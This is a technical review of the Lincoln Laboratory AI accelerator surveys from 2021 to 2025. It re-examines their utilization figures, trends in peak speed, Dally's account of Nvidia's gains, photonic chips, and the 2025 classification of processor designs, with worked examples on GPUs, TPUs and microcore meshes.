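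38,010 × 4 billion = 152 trillion operations per second, or 152 TOPS

The paper puts the A100's utilization at 24%, which implies a peak of roughly 630 TOPS. That is consistent with an int8 peak of 624 TOPS, twice the 312 that the survey plots for fp16.

### What the utilization table contains

The table below gives the team's results for 16 devices, from highest to lowest. The paper does not list the peak speeds, but figures on the team's data pages for 2020 and 2022 reproduce 14 of the percentages. Peak speeds marked with an asterisk are inferred from the percentages. The last column, which is not in the paper, doubles the utilization.

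| Device | Design | Images per second | TOPS | Peak TOPS | Utilization | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habana Goya | dataflow | 15,433 | 61.7 | 100 | 62% | 124% |
| Nvidia V100 | GPU | 7,907 | 31.6 | 56* | 56% | 112% |
| Kalray Coolidge | manycore | 6,000 | 12 | 24 | 50% | 100% |
| GreenWaves GAP9 | dataflow | 83.9 | 0.0489 | 0.106 | 46% | 92% |
| Achronix VectorPath | dataflow | 8,600 | 34.4 | 86 | 40% | 80% |
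| Two Intel Xeon 8280s | manycore | 3,248 | 13.0 | 38.7 | 34% | 68% |
| Cambricon MLU100 | dataflow | 10,000 | 40 | 128 | 31% | 62% |
| Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier | GPU | 2,072 | 8.3 | 32 | 26% | 52% |
| Nvidia A100 | GPU | 38,010 | 152 | 624* | 24% | 48% |
| Tenstorrent Grayskull | manycore | 22,431 | 89.7 | 368 | 24% | 48% |
| Nvidia Jetson Xavier NX | GPU | 1,165 | 4.7 | 21 | 22% | 44% |
| NovuMind NovuTensor | dataflow | 697 | 2.8 | 15 | 19% | 38% |
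| Nvidia T4 | GPU | 4,292 | 17.2 | 131 | 13% | 26% |
| Groq TSP | dataflow | 21,700 | 86.8 | 820 | 11% | 22% |
| Mythic M1108 | analog in-memory | 900 | 3.6 | 35 | 10% | 20% |
| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 | dataflow | 7,807 | 31 | 400 | 8% | 16% |

A dataflow chip passes numbers from one arithmetic unit to the next along a route planned in advance, and a manycore chip has many separate processor cores. Only the A100, the two Jetsons and the Qualcomm device have MLPerf results. The other speeds come from companies, analysts and the trade press. The paper labels the MLPerf network "ResNext-50", but the test uses ResNet-50. The error doesn't affect the percentages, because the team's arithmetic assumes 4 billion operations for either network.

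The paper also includes four generations of Google's data center chips, for which Google had published average utilization across the eight models it used most. The averages were 20% for the TPU1, 51% for the TPU2, 38% for the TPU3 and 33% for the TPU4i. Multiplying these by the peak speeds in the 2022 data gives about 47 TOPS for the TPU3 and 46 for the TPU4i. The TPU4i was therefore about as fast in use as the TPU3, with a peak power of 175 watts instead of 450.

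Reuther and colleagues concluded that almost all the accelerators exceeded 20% utilization. The actual count is 14 of 20, with the TPU1 at exactly 20%. They considered this a good result because even 10% is often hard to reach on dense calculations, and they expected better software to raise utilization on the devices that fell below 20%. They found no link between utilization and a device's technology, number format or intended use.

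### Multiply-adds counted once and twice

The mismatch in the 2019 device test also appears here. Albanie's table, as Reuther and colleagues note, counts each multiply-add as one operation, but most of the peak speeds count it as two. *AIPerf* (2020) counts 390 trillion operations for one pass of ResNet-50 over ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, or 7.8 billion per image, about twice the survey's 4 billion.

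Groq's peak speed counts each multiply-add as two operations, as vendors usually do. The 2020 paper gives the chip just over 400,000 multiply-add units, and TechSpot lists 1,000 TOPS at a clock rate of 1.25 GHz. At that rate, 400,000 units complete 500 trillion multiply-adds per second, or 1,000 trillion operations. The published utilization is therefore half the correct value for Groq, and probably for most of the other devices.

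Groq's row has two further problems, one that lowers the utilization figure and one that raises it. The team's peak of 820 TOPS corresponds to a clock of about 1 GHz, but Groq says the chip reached 21,700 images per second at 900 MHz, where the peak would be about 740 TOPS. The 21,700 figure also covers only the arithmetic. With data moving in and out, Groq measured 18,900 images per second, or 151 TOPS when a multiply-add counts as two operations. Against the 740 TOPS peak, utilization is about 20%, nearly double the published 11%.

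Doubling cannot be right for every row, because no device can exceed its true peak. Doubling Goya's measured speed to match how vendors count operations gives 123 TOPS, which is above its listed peak of 100. That peak is the team's own estimate, based on the number of multiply-add units and an assumed clock rate of 1.5 GHz. The 2019 data had listed 57 TOPS for the same product. The estimate of 100 is either too low or counts each multiply-add once, in which case 62% would be correct. There is no way to tell which without a peak figure from Habana.

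For the V100, the implied peak of 56 TOPS does not match the other published figures. The survey's plot uses 125 TOPS in fp16, and TechSpot gives the same figure for fp16 and 250 for int8. A peak of 56 is roughly four times the card's ordinary 32-bit speed, which it might reach if each 32-bit unit handled four 8-bit numbers at once. But the measured speed is higher, at 63 TOPS counting each multiply-add as two operations, so other circuits must have done at least some of the work. The card's utilization was 51% if it ran the network in fp16, or 25% if TechSpot's int8 figure is the right peak to use.

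Kalray's chip comes out at exactly 100%, which is also implausible. Its speed is for GoogLeNet, and the team's figure of 12 TOPS assumes that the network needs 2 billion multiply-adds per image. It needs about 1.5 billion, which lowers the result to 75%.

### The wrong Qualcomm device

Qualcomm's 8% probably comes from dividing the speed of a small module by the peak of a much larger card. Frumusanu (2020), in *Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 Now Sampling*, reported that 400 TOPS is the peak of a 75-watt card. Qualcomm also puts the chip in 25-watt and 15-watt modules, where it lowers the clock rate and can switch off some cores. In MLPerf v1.0, Qualcomm entered a server with five of the cards, and a development kit in the category for devices outside data centers. Qualcomm (2021) describes its entries in that category as the two modules.

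The next round of MLPerf makes the mix-up clearer. Qualcomm (2022) lists 5,729 images per second for the 15-watt module, 8,911 for the 25-watt module and 22,667 for the full card. The survey's 7,807 is within the modules' range and only about a third of the card's speed. Gwennap's *Nvidia Orin Appears in MLPerf* later gave a similar speed for the card, 23,808 images per second at 75 watts.

At 22,667 images per second, the card's utilization is 23% by the Lincoln team's method and 45% with multiply-adds counted twice. The module's utilization depends on its peak, which was certainly lower than 400 TOPS. Qualcomm (2022) rated the accelerators in three later products for use outside data centers at 70 or 200 TOPS. If the module's peak was 200 TOPS, its utilization at the survey's 7,807 images per second would be 31% with multiply-adds counted twice.

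### Which findings survive

These corrections strengthen the finding that most devices exceed 20%. With multiply-adds counted as two operations and the Qualcomm row corrected, every device for which the team calculated a percentage reaches about 20% or more. The ranking is much less reliable, because the two highest percentages depend on doubtful peak speeds and the lowest belongs to a different product.

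The table is also too small to show that technology makes no difference. Dataflow chips range from 8% to 62% and GPUs from 13% to 56%, but both ranges include rows with errors. The table has only one analog chip, and nearly all the other devices ran in int8, so the team had little chance of detecting an effect from number format.

Thirteen of the 16 devices ran ResNet-50, a small network by data center standards. Its roughly 25 million weights take up 25 megabytes in int8, and Qualcomm's chip has 144 megabytes of built-in memory. Frumusanu warned that ResNet-50 was a best case for the chip, and Qualcomm acknowledged that the chip would perform differently on networks too large for that memory. For those networks, the chip has to fetch data over a connection that carries 134 gigabytes per second, less than a tenth of the A100's memory bandwidth.

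## 2022 and 2023: where ten years of faster chips came from

After checking peak speeds against measured ones in 2021, the team studied how peak speeds had changed over time. *AI and ML Accelerator Survey and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2022) updated the main plot to July 2022 and added two plots based on release dates. New products were arriving at a modest pace, which the team thought reasonable because companies reported spending three or four years on a first accelerator and at least two or three on its successor.

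### Two plots against time

One of the new plots shows release date against peak speed, with separate points for different number formats. The other adds the manufacturing process, such as 28 or 7 nanometers. It uses each chip's int8 speed, or the speed in its lowest-precision format if the chip doesn't support int8, as with Nvidia's K20.

Within any one format, the largest gain was 1.5 orders of magnitude in ten years. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this means

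10^1.5 ≈ 32 times in ten years

32^(1/10) ≈ 1.41 times a year

At that rate, speed doubles every two years. This is the pace of Moore's law, which the same paper lists among the trends that have ended.

The yearly rate is accurate only for a format that was in use for all ten years. fp32 was, but Nvidia's GPUs gained fp16 only around 2015. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, lists the P100 plug-in card of 2016 at 19 TOPS in 16-bit arithmetic and the H100 plug-in card of 2022 at 760. That is a 40-fold gain in six years, slightly above the survey's maximum and much faster per year. A trend within one format can also include a major change in design. Tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices in one step, account for a factor of 3.8 in this gain, because the H100 card reaches only 200 TOPS in fp16 without them.

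### What smaller number formats add

Reuther and colleagues concluded that chips had gained much of their speed by supporting lower-precision formats, but did not give a figure. The table below gives an estimate for two Nvidia GPUs, the K20X of 2012 and the fastest version of the H100. The first three speeds come from Epoch AI and the last from the Hot Chips slides *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023).

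| Change | TOPS before | TOPS after | Gain | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years of progress in fp32 | 3.9 | 67 | 17 times | 1.2 |
| From fp32 to int8 on tensor cores | 67 | 2,000 | 30 times | 1.5 |
| Skipping zeros in the weights | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2 times | 0.3 |
| Total | 3.9 | 4,000 | about 1,000 times | 3.0 |

The gains multiply, so their orders of magnitude add up. Measured in orders of magnitude, half of the total gain came from the smaller number format and the circuits built for it. The survey's plot of manufacturing processes includes this extra gain because it shows old chips at their fp32 speeds and new ones at their int8 speeds.

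Epoch AI finds that int8 on tensor cores is about 13 times as fast as ordinary fp32 on average. For the H100 it reports a ratio of 59, but the speeds in its own table give only 30. Epoch AI evidently got the higher figure by assuming that half of the weights are zero.

### What the plots leave mixed together

The plots cover a selected group of chips, which the paper calls a smaller subset of its main list without explaining the choice. Three of the chips it names, Nvidia's K20 and K80 and AMD's Mi8, are not on the main list. A different selection could change the slope, particularly in the early years, when there were few AI chips to choose from.

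Newer chips differ from older ones in several ways at once. They are usually made with a finer manufacturing process, but they may also have more silicon, new circuits and a higher power limit. A plot of speed against date cannot show how much each change contributed to the gain in speed.

Graphcore's Bow accelerator, new in the 2022 survey, is a rare case in which most of the design stayed the same. Graphcore bonded its existing chip to a second wafer that improved the supply of power and the clock signal. Speed rose by 40% and speed per watt by 16%, which means power rose by about 21% (1.40 divided by 1.16). On a plot of speed against release date, this would look like any other gain between generations.

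### Nvidia's account of its own gains

In a 2023 talk, Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, tried to separate the causes of a thousandfold gain in the inference speed of a single GPU over ten years. Merritt summarizes the talk in *Heeding Huang's Law*. Dally's *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) extends the comparison to Nvidia's B200, which reaches 20,000 TOPS in fp4, about 5,000 times the speed of the K20X.

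| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | Share of the B200 gain, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16 times | 32 times | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 times | 12.5 times | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 times | 3 times | 13% |
| Skipping zeros | 2 times | 2 times | 8% |
| Chip area | – | 2 times | 8% |
| Product | 1,000 times | 4,800 times | 100% |

Dally (2026), in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, explained how he arrived at these factors. The gain from number formats comes from smaller multipliers, since halving the number of bits cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter. Going from 32 bits to 8 halves the number of bits twice, for a gain of 4 × 4 = 16. Dally said the step from 8 bits to 4 gave almost another factor of four, but a total of 32 implies a factor of only two. The B200's peak speed also doubles in that step,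 from 10,000 TOPS in fp8 to 20,000 in fp4.

The gain from complex instructions comes from spreading a fixed cost over more arithmetic. Before a GPU can calculate anything, it must fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction, on an older 45-nanometer process. A single multiply-add costs only 1.5 picojoules, so nearly all the energy goes to overhead. Larger instructions share the 30 picojoules among many operations:

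| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic, picojoules | Overhead, picojoules | Total per operation, picojoules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiply-add | 2 | 1.5 | 30 | 15.8 |
| Sum of four products | 8 | 6 | 30 | 4.5 |
| Product of two 4 × 4 matrices | 128 | 110 | 30 | 1.1 |

The matrix instruction, which Nvidia markets as tensor cores, uses about one-fourteenth as much energy per operation as the single multiply-add, close to Dally's factor of 12.5.

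Dally credits the manufacturing process with a factor of three, measured in speed per watt. The process names fell sevenfold, from 28 nanometers to 4, but they no longer match the real dimensions, and the spacing of the metal wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three. The factor of two for chip area comes from the B200, which consists of two chips working as one GPU, each as large as the manufacturing equipment allows.

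Dally's list probably overstates the gains from formats and instructions. Ordinary fp32 arithmetic gains nothing from smaller formats, matrix instructions or skipped zeros, so by his factors fp32 speed should have risen only by a factor of 2.5 between the K20X and the H100, but it rose by a factor of 17. Formats and instructions should also make the H100 200 times as fast in int8 as in fp32, but the actual ratio without skipped zeros is 30. Both mismatches are about sevenfold. Dally's factors are closer to estimates of the energy each change saves per operation than to measurements of how much faster each change made the chips.

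The list also omits power. Dally's slides show a 5,000-fold gain in speed but a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency, so the B200 must draw about four times as much power as the K20X. Doubling the chip area would explain only a twofold increase.

### Where the estimates agree

Epoch AI finds that 16-bit speed without tensor cores grew by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years, and that fp32 speed followed a similar trend. At that rate, speed increases about 22-fold in ten years. This is consistent with the survey's 32-fold increase, because the survey's figure is a maximum and Epoch's trend is closer to an average. Rahman finds a similar pace for operations per watt in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*.

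Epoch AI also credits tensor cores and AI number formats with about half of the overall improvement since their introduction, and comparing the K20X with the H100 gives the same share. The share is higher in Dally's 2023 breakdown, where formats and instructions make up about 77% of the total, but they are the largest source of gains there too.

The accounts differ most on manufacturing. Epoch AI names rising transistor counts and better manufacturing among the main causes, whereas Dally gives them a small role. Much of this disagreement comes from what each measures. A finer manufacturing process saves some energy per operation, which improves speed per watt, the measure Dally uses. It also fits more arithmetic units on the chip. These make the chip faster if the buyer can supply the power, but speed per watt leaves out that gain.

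Epoch AI's current headline estimate, in *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), is that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in the number format, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving the size of its numbers shows no gain. Excluding the speedup from skipping zeros, the H100 is about 127 times as fast as the K20X by this measure, rather than 500 times.

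Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. This average depends on what people buy, and most of the money went to Nvidia, whose chips cost more for the same performance than some of Google's and Amazon's. The price trend cannot directly confirm the survey's rate, but it shows that chips kept improving quickly even when gains from smaller number formats are excluded.

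### Fp8 and hotter cards

In 2022 the team noted that chip makers were adopting fp8 for training. Nvidia's H100, Intel's Gaudi2 and a future Graphcore chip were to support it. The industry was still debating whether int4 was accurate enough for inference. Maxim's MAX78000, which draws at most 30 milliwatts and is designed for battery-powered devices, already offered weights of 1, 2, 4 or 8 bits.

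Limits were rising at the high-power end of the plot. Nvidia's H100 draws up to 700 watts in the version that mounts directly on a server's circuit board, compared with 400 for the A100, and Intel set the Gaudi2's limit at 650. The team expected a new standard to raise the 300-watt limit for plug-in cards.

Higher power explains a good part of the H100's speed gain over the A100. Slides from a 2022 talk by Dally to an ACM chapter list the A100 at 1,248 TOPS in int8, counting skipped zeros, which is 3.1 TOPS per watt. The H100's 4,000 TOPS at 700 watts come to 5.7 TOPS per watt. Speed rose 3.2 times, but efficiency rose only 1.8 times, while power rose 1.75 times. A later set of slides by Dally lists 9 TOPS per watt for the H100, which does not fit the speed and power listed beside it. The survey's main plot separates efficiency gains from power increases better than its trend plots do, because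 a chip that gains speed only by drawing more power moves along a line of equal efficiency.

### Accelerators for science

Reuther and colleagues also noticed in 2022 that researchers were running other kinds of mathematics on AI chips. Many physical simulations use a stencil, a rule that updates each point on a grid from its neighbors. For heat spreading along a metal rod, a simple stencil is

new temperature = 0.25 × left neighbor + 0.5 × the point itself + 0.25 × right neighbor

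A point at 40 degrees between two neighbors at 20 degrees moves to 5 + 20 + 5 = 30. This is a weighted sum, like those in a convolutional layer. Updating each point takes only nearby data, so a chip with many small cores can give each core a patch of the grid and pass values between neighboring cores.

Cerebras ran stencils on its wafer-sized chip, and researchers at the University of Bristol ran them on Graphcore's. Google's researchers used the company's data center chips to predict floods, simulate how molecules move, reconstruct MRI scans and price financial risks by random sampling. They also used the chips for large-scale linear algebra and the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The Lincoln team saw these projects as an early sign of wider use and named signal processing, fluid dynamics and weather simulation as good candidates.

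The survey's speeds are a poor guide for such uses because it usually plots int8 or 16-bit speeds. Dally said in the 2026 talk that Nvidia had built fp64 into its GPUs because high-performance computing needed it. A chip that is very fast in int8 may be slow in the formats a simulation requires, or may not support them at all. A scientist choosing hardware would have to look up the speeds for those formats separately.

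### The 2023 paper

The 2023 paper gave the survey its name and is mostly an update. Reuther and colleagues wrote that the overall trends had changed little, even though large generative models had become famous since the last edition. Companies were training these models on the same accelerators they used for smaller ones, but were connecting many more accelerators over fast networks. The survey covers single devices and servers, so its plot did not show this growth in the number of accelerators.

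The main improvement was a separate enlarged plot for each of the five market groups. In 2022 the team enlarged only the most crowded region, where cards for data centers and computers for vehicles overlapped. The new plots make it much easier to compare devices that might compete for the same job, but they don't correct for differences in what the power figure covers. As the team warned in 2022, a very low-power product often includes a processor, audio converters and encryption circuits as well as the AI accelerator. The other components add to the product's power use but not to its peak speed.

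Many of the additions were for data centers. The list gained four AMD GPUs, after having none in 2022, and Intel's Ponte Vecchio, for which Intel had now released enough figures. It also gained the A800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market with about 70% of the A100's peak speed. China's Biren joined two chips in one package to make its BR100, and AMD planned to combine six GPU chips and two CPU chips in its MI300A. Both designs add silicon area by combining chips, as Nvidia later did with the B200.

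Among the small devices, the MX3 from the startup MemryX draws about 1 watt and lets users choose 4-, 8- or 16-bit weights for each layer. Hailo's new camera chip draws less than 2 watts. Esperanto's first chip has 1,088 small processor cores and targets recommendation systems, which mix matrix arithmetic with other kinds of work. The team did not update its trend plots in this paper or the 2025 one.

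### Spiking chips and memristors

The 2022 paper returned to the unconventional designs that the team had mostly set aside a year earlier. Reuther and colleagues complained that "neuromorphic" had become vague because industry used it for almost any circuit that resembled a brain in some way, which could include most of the survey. They therefore concentrated on chips that communicate by spikes.

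Intel had the largest research program. Users had tried its Loihi chip for recognizing targets in radar images and analyzing road scenes. The startup Innatera had announced a commercial spiking processor and demonstrated it on one task, but had not published its peak speed or power. Memristors, electrical components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them, were further from the market. The startup Knowm sold samples and a test kit, and the team thought its accelerator was probably a few years away.

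In 2025 Reuther and colleagues still described both technologies as promising research. The closest to a commercial success was IBM's NorthPole, which draws on lessons from the TrueNorth project. NorthPole has 256 cores and uses ordinary 8-, 4- and 2-bit digital arithmetic, so the team could plot it like any other inference chip.

### Computing with light

Most of the photonic chips that the team followed in 2022 multiply with a device called a Mach–Zehnder interferometer. It splits a beam of light into two paths, delays one of them slightly and brings them back together. If the two waves arrive in step, all the light gets through, and if they arrive exactly out of step, they cancel. In between, an ideal device gives

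light out = light in × cos²(delay ÷ 2)

where the delay is an angle and a full wave is 360 degrees. A delay of 90 degrees lets half of the light through, which multiplies the input by 0.5. A grid of these devices can multiply a whole set of inputs by a matrix as the light passes through. As with Mythic's analog chip, converting to and from digital numbers takes power.

Lightmatter, Lightelligence, LightOn and Optalysys had announced photonic processors, and several suggested they would publish speed and power figures later in 2022. In 2025 the team was still waiting for commercial accelerators from Lightmatter, Lightelligence and LightOn, adding "we are assured that they are coming!" Lightmatter did publish a paper in *Nature* in April 2025 showing a transformer and ResNet running on a photonic chip, according to Jon Peddie Research.

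The first commercial product to catch the team's attention was a photonic processor from Q.ANT, a German company spun out of the laser maker Trumpf. Optics and Photonics News' *Q.ANT Launches Photonic Processor* reported its launch in November 2024 as a card inside a standard server. The 2025 survey described it as an exciting development but did not plot it, and listed it among the products for which the team was still awaiting details. Q.ANT planned to match and then overtake conventional chips within a few years.

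Computing centers have since installed the product. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich installed the first version, initially to classify satellite and aerial images, according to Converge Digest. Q.ANT (2025) announced a second generation, the NPU 2, in November 2025, and The Quantum Insider's *Q.ANT Releases New Photonic Processor for AI and HPC* (2025) said the first shipments would come in early 2026. The NPU 2 was at Leibniz by March 2026, for what Photonics Online's *Higher Performance, Less Energy* (2026) describes as a production evaluation. Jon Peddie Research also lists processors at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, with two more centers due to receive them in early 2026.

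At launch, the company advertised a 30-fold improvement in energy efficiency. Electro Optics' *'World first' industry-ready photonic co-processor* reports a claim of six times the efficiency and 50 times the throughput of conventional electronics, and the March 2026 announcement gives a figure of up to 90 times lower power per workload. These figures must refer to different comparisons, and the survey could not plot any of them.

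Q.ANT's processor works alongside ordinary processors, rather than replacing a GPU, on tasks such as image analysis, physics simulation and combining sensor data. According to Jon Peddie Research, the company's head, Michael Förtsch, acknowledges that it is not yet worthwhile for running large language models. Dally, whose employer has an obvious interest in the matter, said in 2026 that computing without silicon was not yet competitive. The evidence so far supports him for mainstream AI, but a specialized coprocessor could still be worth buying for the image and sensor work that the laboratory's sponsors care about.

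## 2025: seven kinds of processor compared

The team published its sixth paper in October 2025, with data from that summer. The paper's main addition is a table that sorts AI processors by design, whereas the five market groups are based on use. Earlier editions labeled each device by technology, but the labels were crude. In 2021, "dataflow" alone covered 44 of the 80 entries. By 2025, companies had published enough about their chips for Reuther and colleagues to replace that label with more exact categories.

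### The categories and their ratings

In the team's table, a core is a group of arithmetic units under shared control, and a kernel is a small program that does one step of the work, such as multiplying two matrices.

| Category | Arithmetic units per core | Cores per processor | Efficiency | Flexibility | Scheduling | Time to change the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU core | 1–4 | 4–64 | Low | Very high | Dynamic, by instruction | Seconds |
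| CPU vector engine | 8–32 | 4–64 | Medium low | Medium low | Dynamic, by instruction | Seconds |
| Parallel thread accelerator (GPU) | 32–64 | 8–128 | Medium | Medium | Dynamic, by kernel | Seconds to minutes |
| Tensor array (Google TPU, Groq) | 8 × 8 to 256 × 256 | 1–4 | High | Medium low | Static, by kernel | Minutes |
| Microcore mesh (Cerebras, Tenstorrent) | 1–4 | Hundreds to 1 million | High | Medium | Static, by kernel | Minutes to hours |
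| FPGA | Various | Various | High | Low | Fixed | Hours |
| ASIC | Depends on the application | Depends on the application | Very high | Very low | Fixed | Months |

With dynamic scheduling, the hardware chooses the order of work while the program runs. With static scheduling, software sets the order beforehand. On an FPGA or an ASIC, the circuit layout determines the order.

Reuther and colleagues point out that CPU vector engines, such as the AVX2 circuits in the desktop processor from the 2019 test, generally lack the memory coalescing found in GPUs. Coalescing collects values spread at regular intervals through memory into one dense block. Without it, a vector engine can lose time waiting for scattered data.

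The seven kinds of processor range from the CPU to the ASIC. Toward the ASIC end, data travels a shorter distance between calculations and more calculations happen at once, but the chip can do fewer kinds of operation and is harder to reprogram. Shorter distances save energy because, by Dally's figures, fetching an instruction and its numbers takes far more energy than a single multiply-add.

Nearly all the devices in the survey are in the middle of this range. Of the 127 entries in the 2025 list, 46 are GPUs, 42 are microcore meshes (listed as "manycore") and 31 are tensor arrays. The other eight are five analog chips, two CPUs and an FPGA. The seven categories don't include analog chips.

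### One multiplication on a GPU

A single matrix multiplication shows how the three main designs differ. One example in NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* could be a layer with 4,096 inputs and 2,304 outputs, applied to a batch of 1,536 sets of inputs. The layer has 9.4 million weights, and the batch needs 14.5 billion multiply-adds.

On a GPU, the weights start in main memory, on chips attached to the processor. The computer's CPU launches a kernel, which divides the table of results into tiles of 256 by 128. A separate group of threads, called a thread block, computes each of the 9 × 12 = 108 tiles. Nvidia's A100 has 108 cores, which the company calls streaming multiprocessors, so each core gets one block.

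Each block needs 256 rows of weights and 128 sets of inputs. The core copies a slice of each, first to its shared memory and then to its registers, the small memories beside the arithmetic units. It multiplies the slices and adds the products to running totals, then repeats this with the next slices until it has covered all 4,096 terms of each sum. Twelve blocks use the same rows of weights, so every weight goes to twelve different cores.

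The hardware assigns blocks to cores as the cores become free. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* requires that blocks be able to run in any order, which lets the same program work on a GPU with one core or thousands. Within a block, threads run in groups of 32, called warps, and all the threads in a warp execute the same instruction. Each thread can still take its own path through the code, but if only half of a warp follows a branch, the other half waits.

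This flexibility can waste a lot of capacity when the work does not divide evenly. With 1,544 sets of inputs instead of 1,536, the same multiplication has 117 tiles. The A100 runs 108 of them, then runs the last nine while 99 cores do nothing. The time roughly doubles for 0.5% more useful work. NVIDIA fixed the tile size for this demonstration, but its software library normally picks one to suit the matrix.

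To switch models, a GPU user copies new weights into main memory and launches different kernels. The Lincoln team estimates that rewriting and recompiling a kernel takes seconds or minutes.

### The same multiplication on a tensor array

Google's data center chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), also keep the weights in main memory, but their arithmetic hardware is different. A TPU has a few large grids of multiply-add units, called systolic arrays. Each grid is usually 128 by 128, with each unit wired to its neighbors.

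According to How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs*, the chip copies a block of weights from main memory into a smaller on-chip memory and then into the array, where every unit holds one weight. The inputs then flow across the array. Each unit multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the partial sum from the unit above and passes the result down.

A column of three units with weights 0.5, −1 and 4 can process the inputs 2, 3 and 1 as follows:

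1. The top unit multiplies 2 by 0.5 and passes down 1.
2. The middle unit multiplies 3 by −1, adds the 1 and passes down −2.
3. The bottom unit multiplies 1 by 4, adds the −2 and outputs 2.

The inputs must arrive one clock tick apart so each meets the right partial sum. While the middle unit works on this set of inputs, the top unit can start on the next. Once the flow has started, a full array therefore finishes one set of 128 inputs every tick. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* emphasizes that the array does this without going back to memory for partial sums.

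The layer's weights fill 18 × 32 = 576 blocks of 128 by 128. Each block can stay in the array while all 1,536 sets of inputs pass through, so the chip loads each weight once and uses it 1,536 times. Eight more sets of inputs would add only eight ticks per block, or 0.5%, whereas they doubled the time on the A100. But a TPU is inefficient when the layer does not divide evenly into blocks. A 2,305th output would need 32 more blocks, each with 127 of its 128 columns idle. Google's newer 256-by-256 arrays need layers twice as wide to keep every unit busy.

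A TPU also has very little control circuitry for the amount of arithmetic it does. In one recent version, a single control unit directs four arrays, with a total of 65,536 multiply-add units, and a vector unit with 2,048 arithmetic units. This saves energy and space, but *How To Scale Your Model* notes that it limits work in which the next step depends on the data. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) counts 528 independent vector units on Nvidia's H100 and 8 on Google's TPU v5p. The H100's many small units make it more flexible, but its peak speed is harder to reach.

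### The same multiplication on a microcore mesh

A microcore mesh has many small cores, each able to run its own program and exchange data with its neighbors. The Cerebras CS-2 has 850,000 simple arithmetic units on one wafer. Tenstorrent's Blackhole has 140 larger processors, each with five cores based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. The chip also has 16 faster RISC-V cores that can run Linux and 52 small ones that manage memory and communication.

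Before the work starts, the compiler divides the model among the cores, and the system loads each core with its share of the weights and code. If the example layer is spread evenly, each arithmetic unit on the CS-2 gets about 11 weights, and each of the Blackhole's 140 processors gets about 67,000.

In a simple layout, the inputs travel along the rows of the mesh. Each core multiplies them by its own weights and sends partial sums to the next core in its column. The calculation resembles the one in a systolic array, except that one part of the mesh can multiply matrices while another handles a different layer or kind of operation. This flexibility also suits scientific work, such as the stencil calculations that Cerebras ran on its wafer.

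Changing the model takes longer than on a GPU because the compiler must both translate the code and decide where to place each piece, so that data travels a short distance and no core waits long for another. Reuther and colleagues say this takes minutes to hours, but that the model then often runs faster and more efficiently than it would on a GPU.

### What static scheduling gains and costs

Static scheduling works for neural networks because a typical network runs the same layers in the same order for every input. A compiler can therefore work out in advance which numbers each unit will need and when. According to *TPU Deep Dive* (2025), Google's compiler plans memory accesses this way, which lets the chip use simple scratchpad memory instead of caches. Software controls a scratchpad directly, so it doesn't need the extra circuits that a cache uses to keep track of which data it holds.

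The compiler must redo its plan when the model's structure changes. This matters little to a company that serves one model for months, but much more to a laboratory whose researchers try a new network every day. That is a good reason for a shared computing center like the LLSC to buy GPUs.

Reuther and colleagues write that users of both tensor arrays and meshes must load the weights and code before running a model, and must load them again to change anything. This describes a mesh well but a TPU less exactly, because a TPU fetches weights from main memory as it works, much as a GPU does. Loading new weights can also be quick. The TPU v5e has 16 gigabytes of main memory and a link to its host computer that carries about 15 gigabytes per second, so the host could fill the memory in about a second, which is less time than recompiling takes.

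Nvidia now also offers tile programming, which moves some planning from the programmer to the compiler. In ordinary GPU code, the programmer writes instructions for each thread, whereas in tile programming the programmer describes operations on blocks of data and the compiler divides them among the threads. The hardware still chooses when each thread block runs, so the GPU remains dynamic in the survey's sense.

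### Why the list has no ASICs

None of the 127 entries is labeled "ASIC". Reuther and colleagues explain that most buyers need the same hardware to run several models. Changing what an ASIC calculates means designing a new chip. The team sees a place for FPGAs in embedded equipment, where the buyer has already settled on a model. An FPGA takes hours to change instead of months, and some now include blocks for tensor arithmetic.

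The reasoning is sound, but ASICs are absent partly because the survey defines the term narrowly, as a chip that can run only one particular computation. Google Cloud calls its TPUs ASICs because Google designed them for one kind of work, machine learning. By that common usage, most of the tensor arrays and meshes on the list are ASICs too. A reader comparing the survey with other sources could easily mistake this difference in terminology for a disagreement about the market.

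### What replaced "dataflow"

In 2021 Reuther and colleagues defined a dataflow processor as one designed for neural networks, in which software explicitly lays out the calculations, memory accesses and communication between arithmetic units. Because this definition doesn't specify the shape of the hardware, it could cover both a TPU with a few large arrays and a Cerebras wafer with hundreds of thousands of small cores, which the 2025 categories separate.

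| Device | Label in 2021 | Label in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google TPU3 | dataflow | tensor |
| Groq Tensor Streaming Processor | dataflow | tensor |
| Habana Goya | dataflow | tensor |
| Cerebras CS-2 | dataflow | manycore |
| Graphcore C2 | dataflow | manycore |
| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 | dataflow | GPU |
| Tenstorrent Grayskull | manycore | manycore |
| Syntiant NDP101 | processor in memory | manycore |
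| Mythic M1108 | processor in memory | analog |

In 2023 Reuther and colleagues moved Google's chips to "tensor" but left those of Groq and Cerebras under "dataflow". They dropped "dataflow" from the list in 2025.

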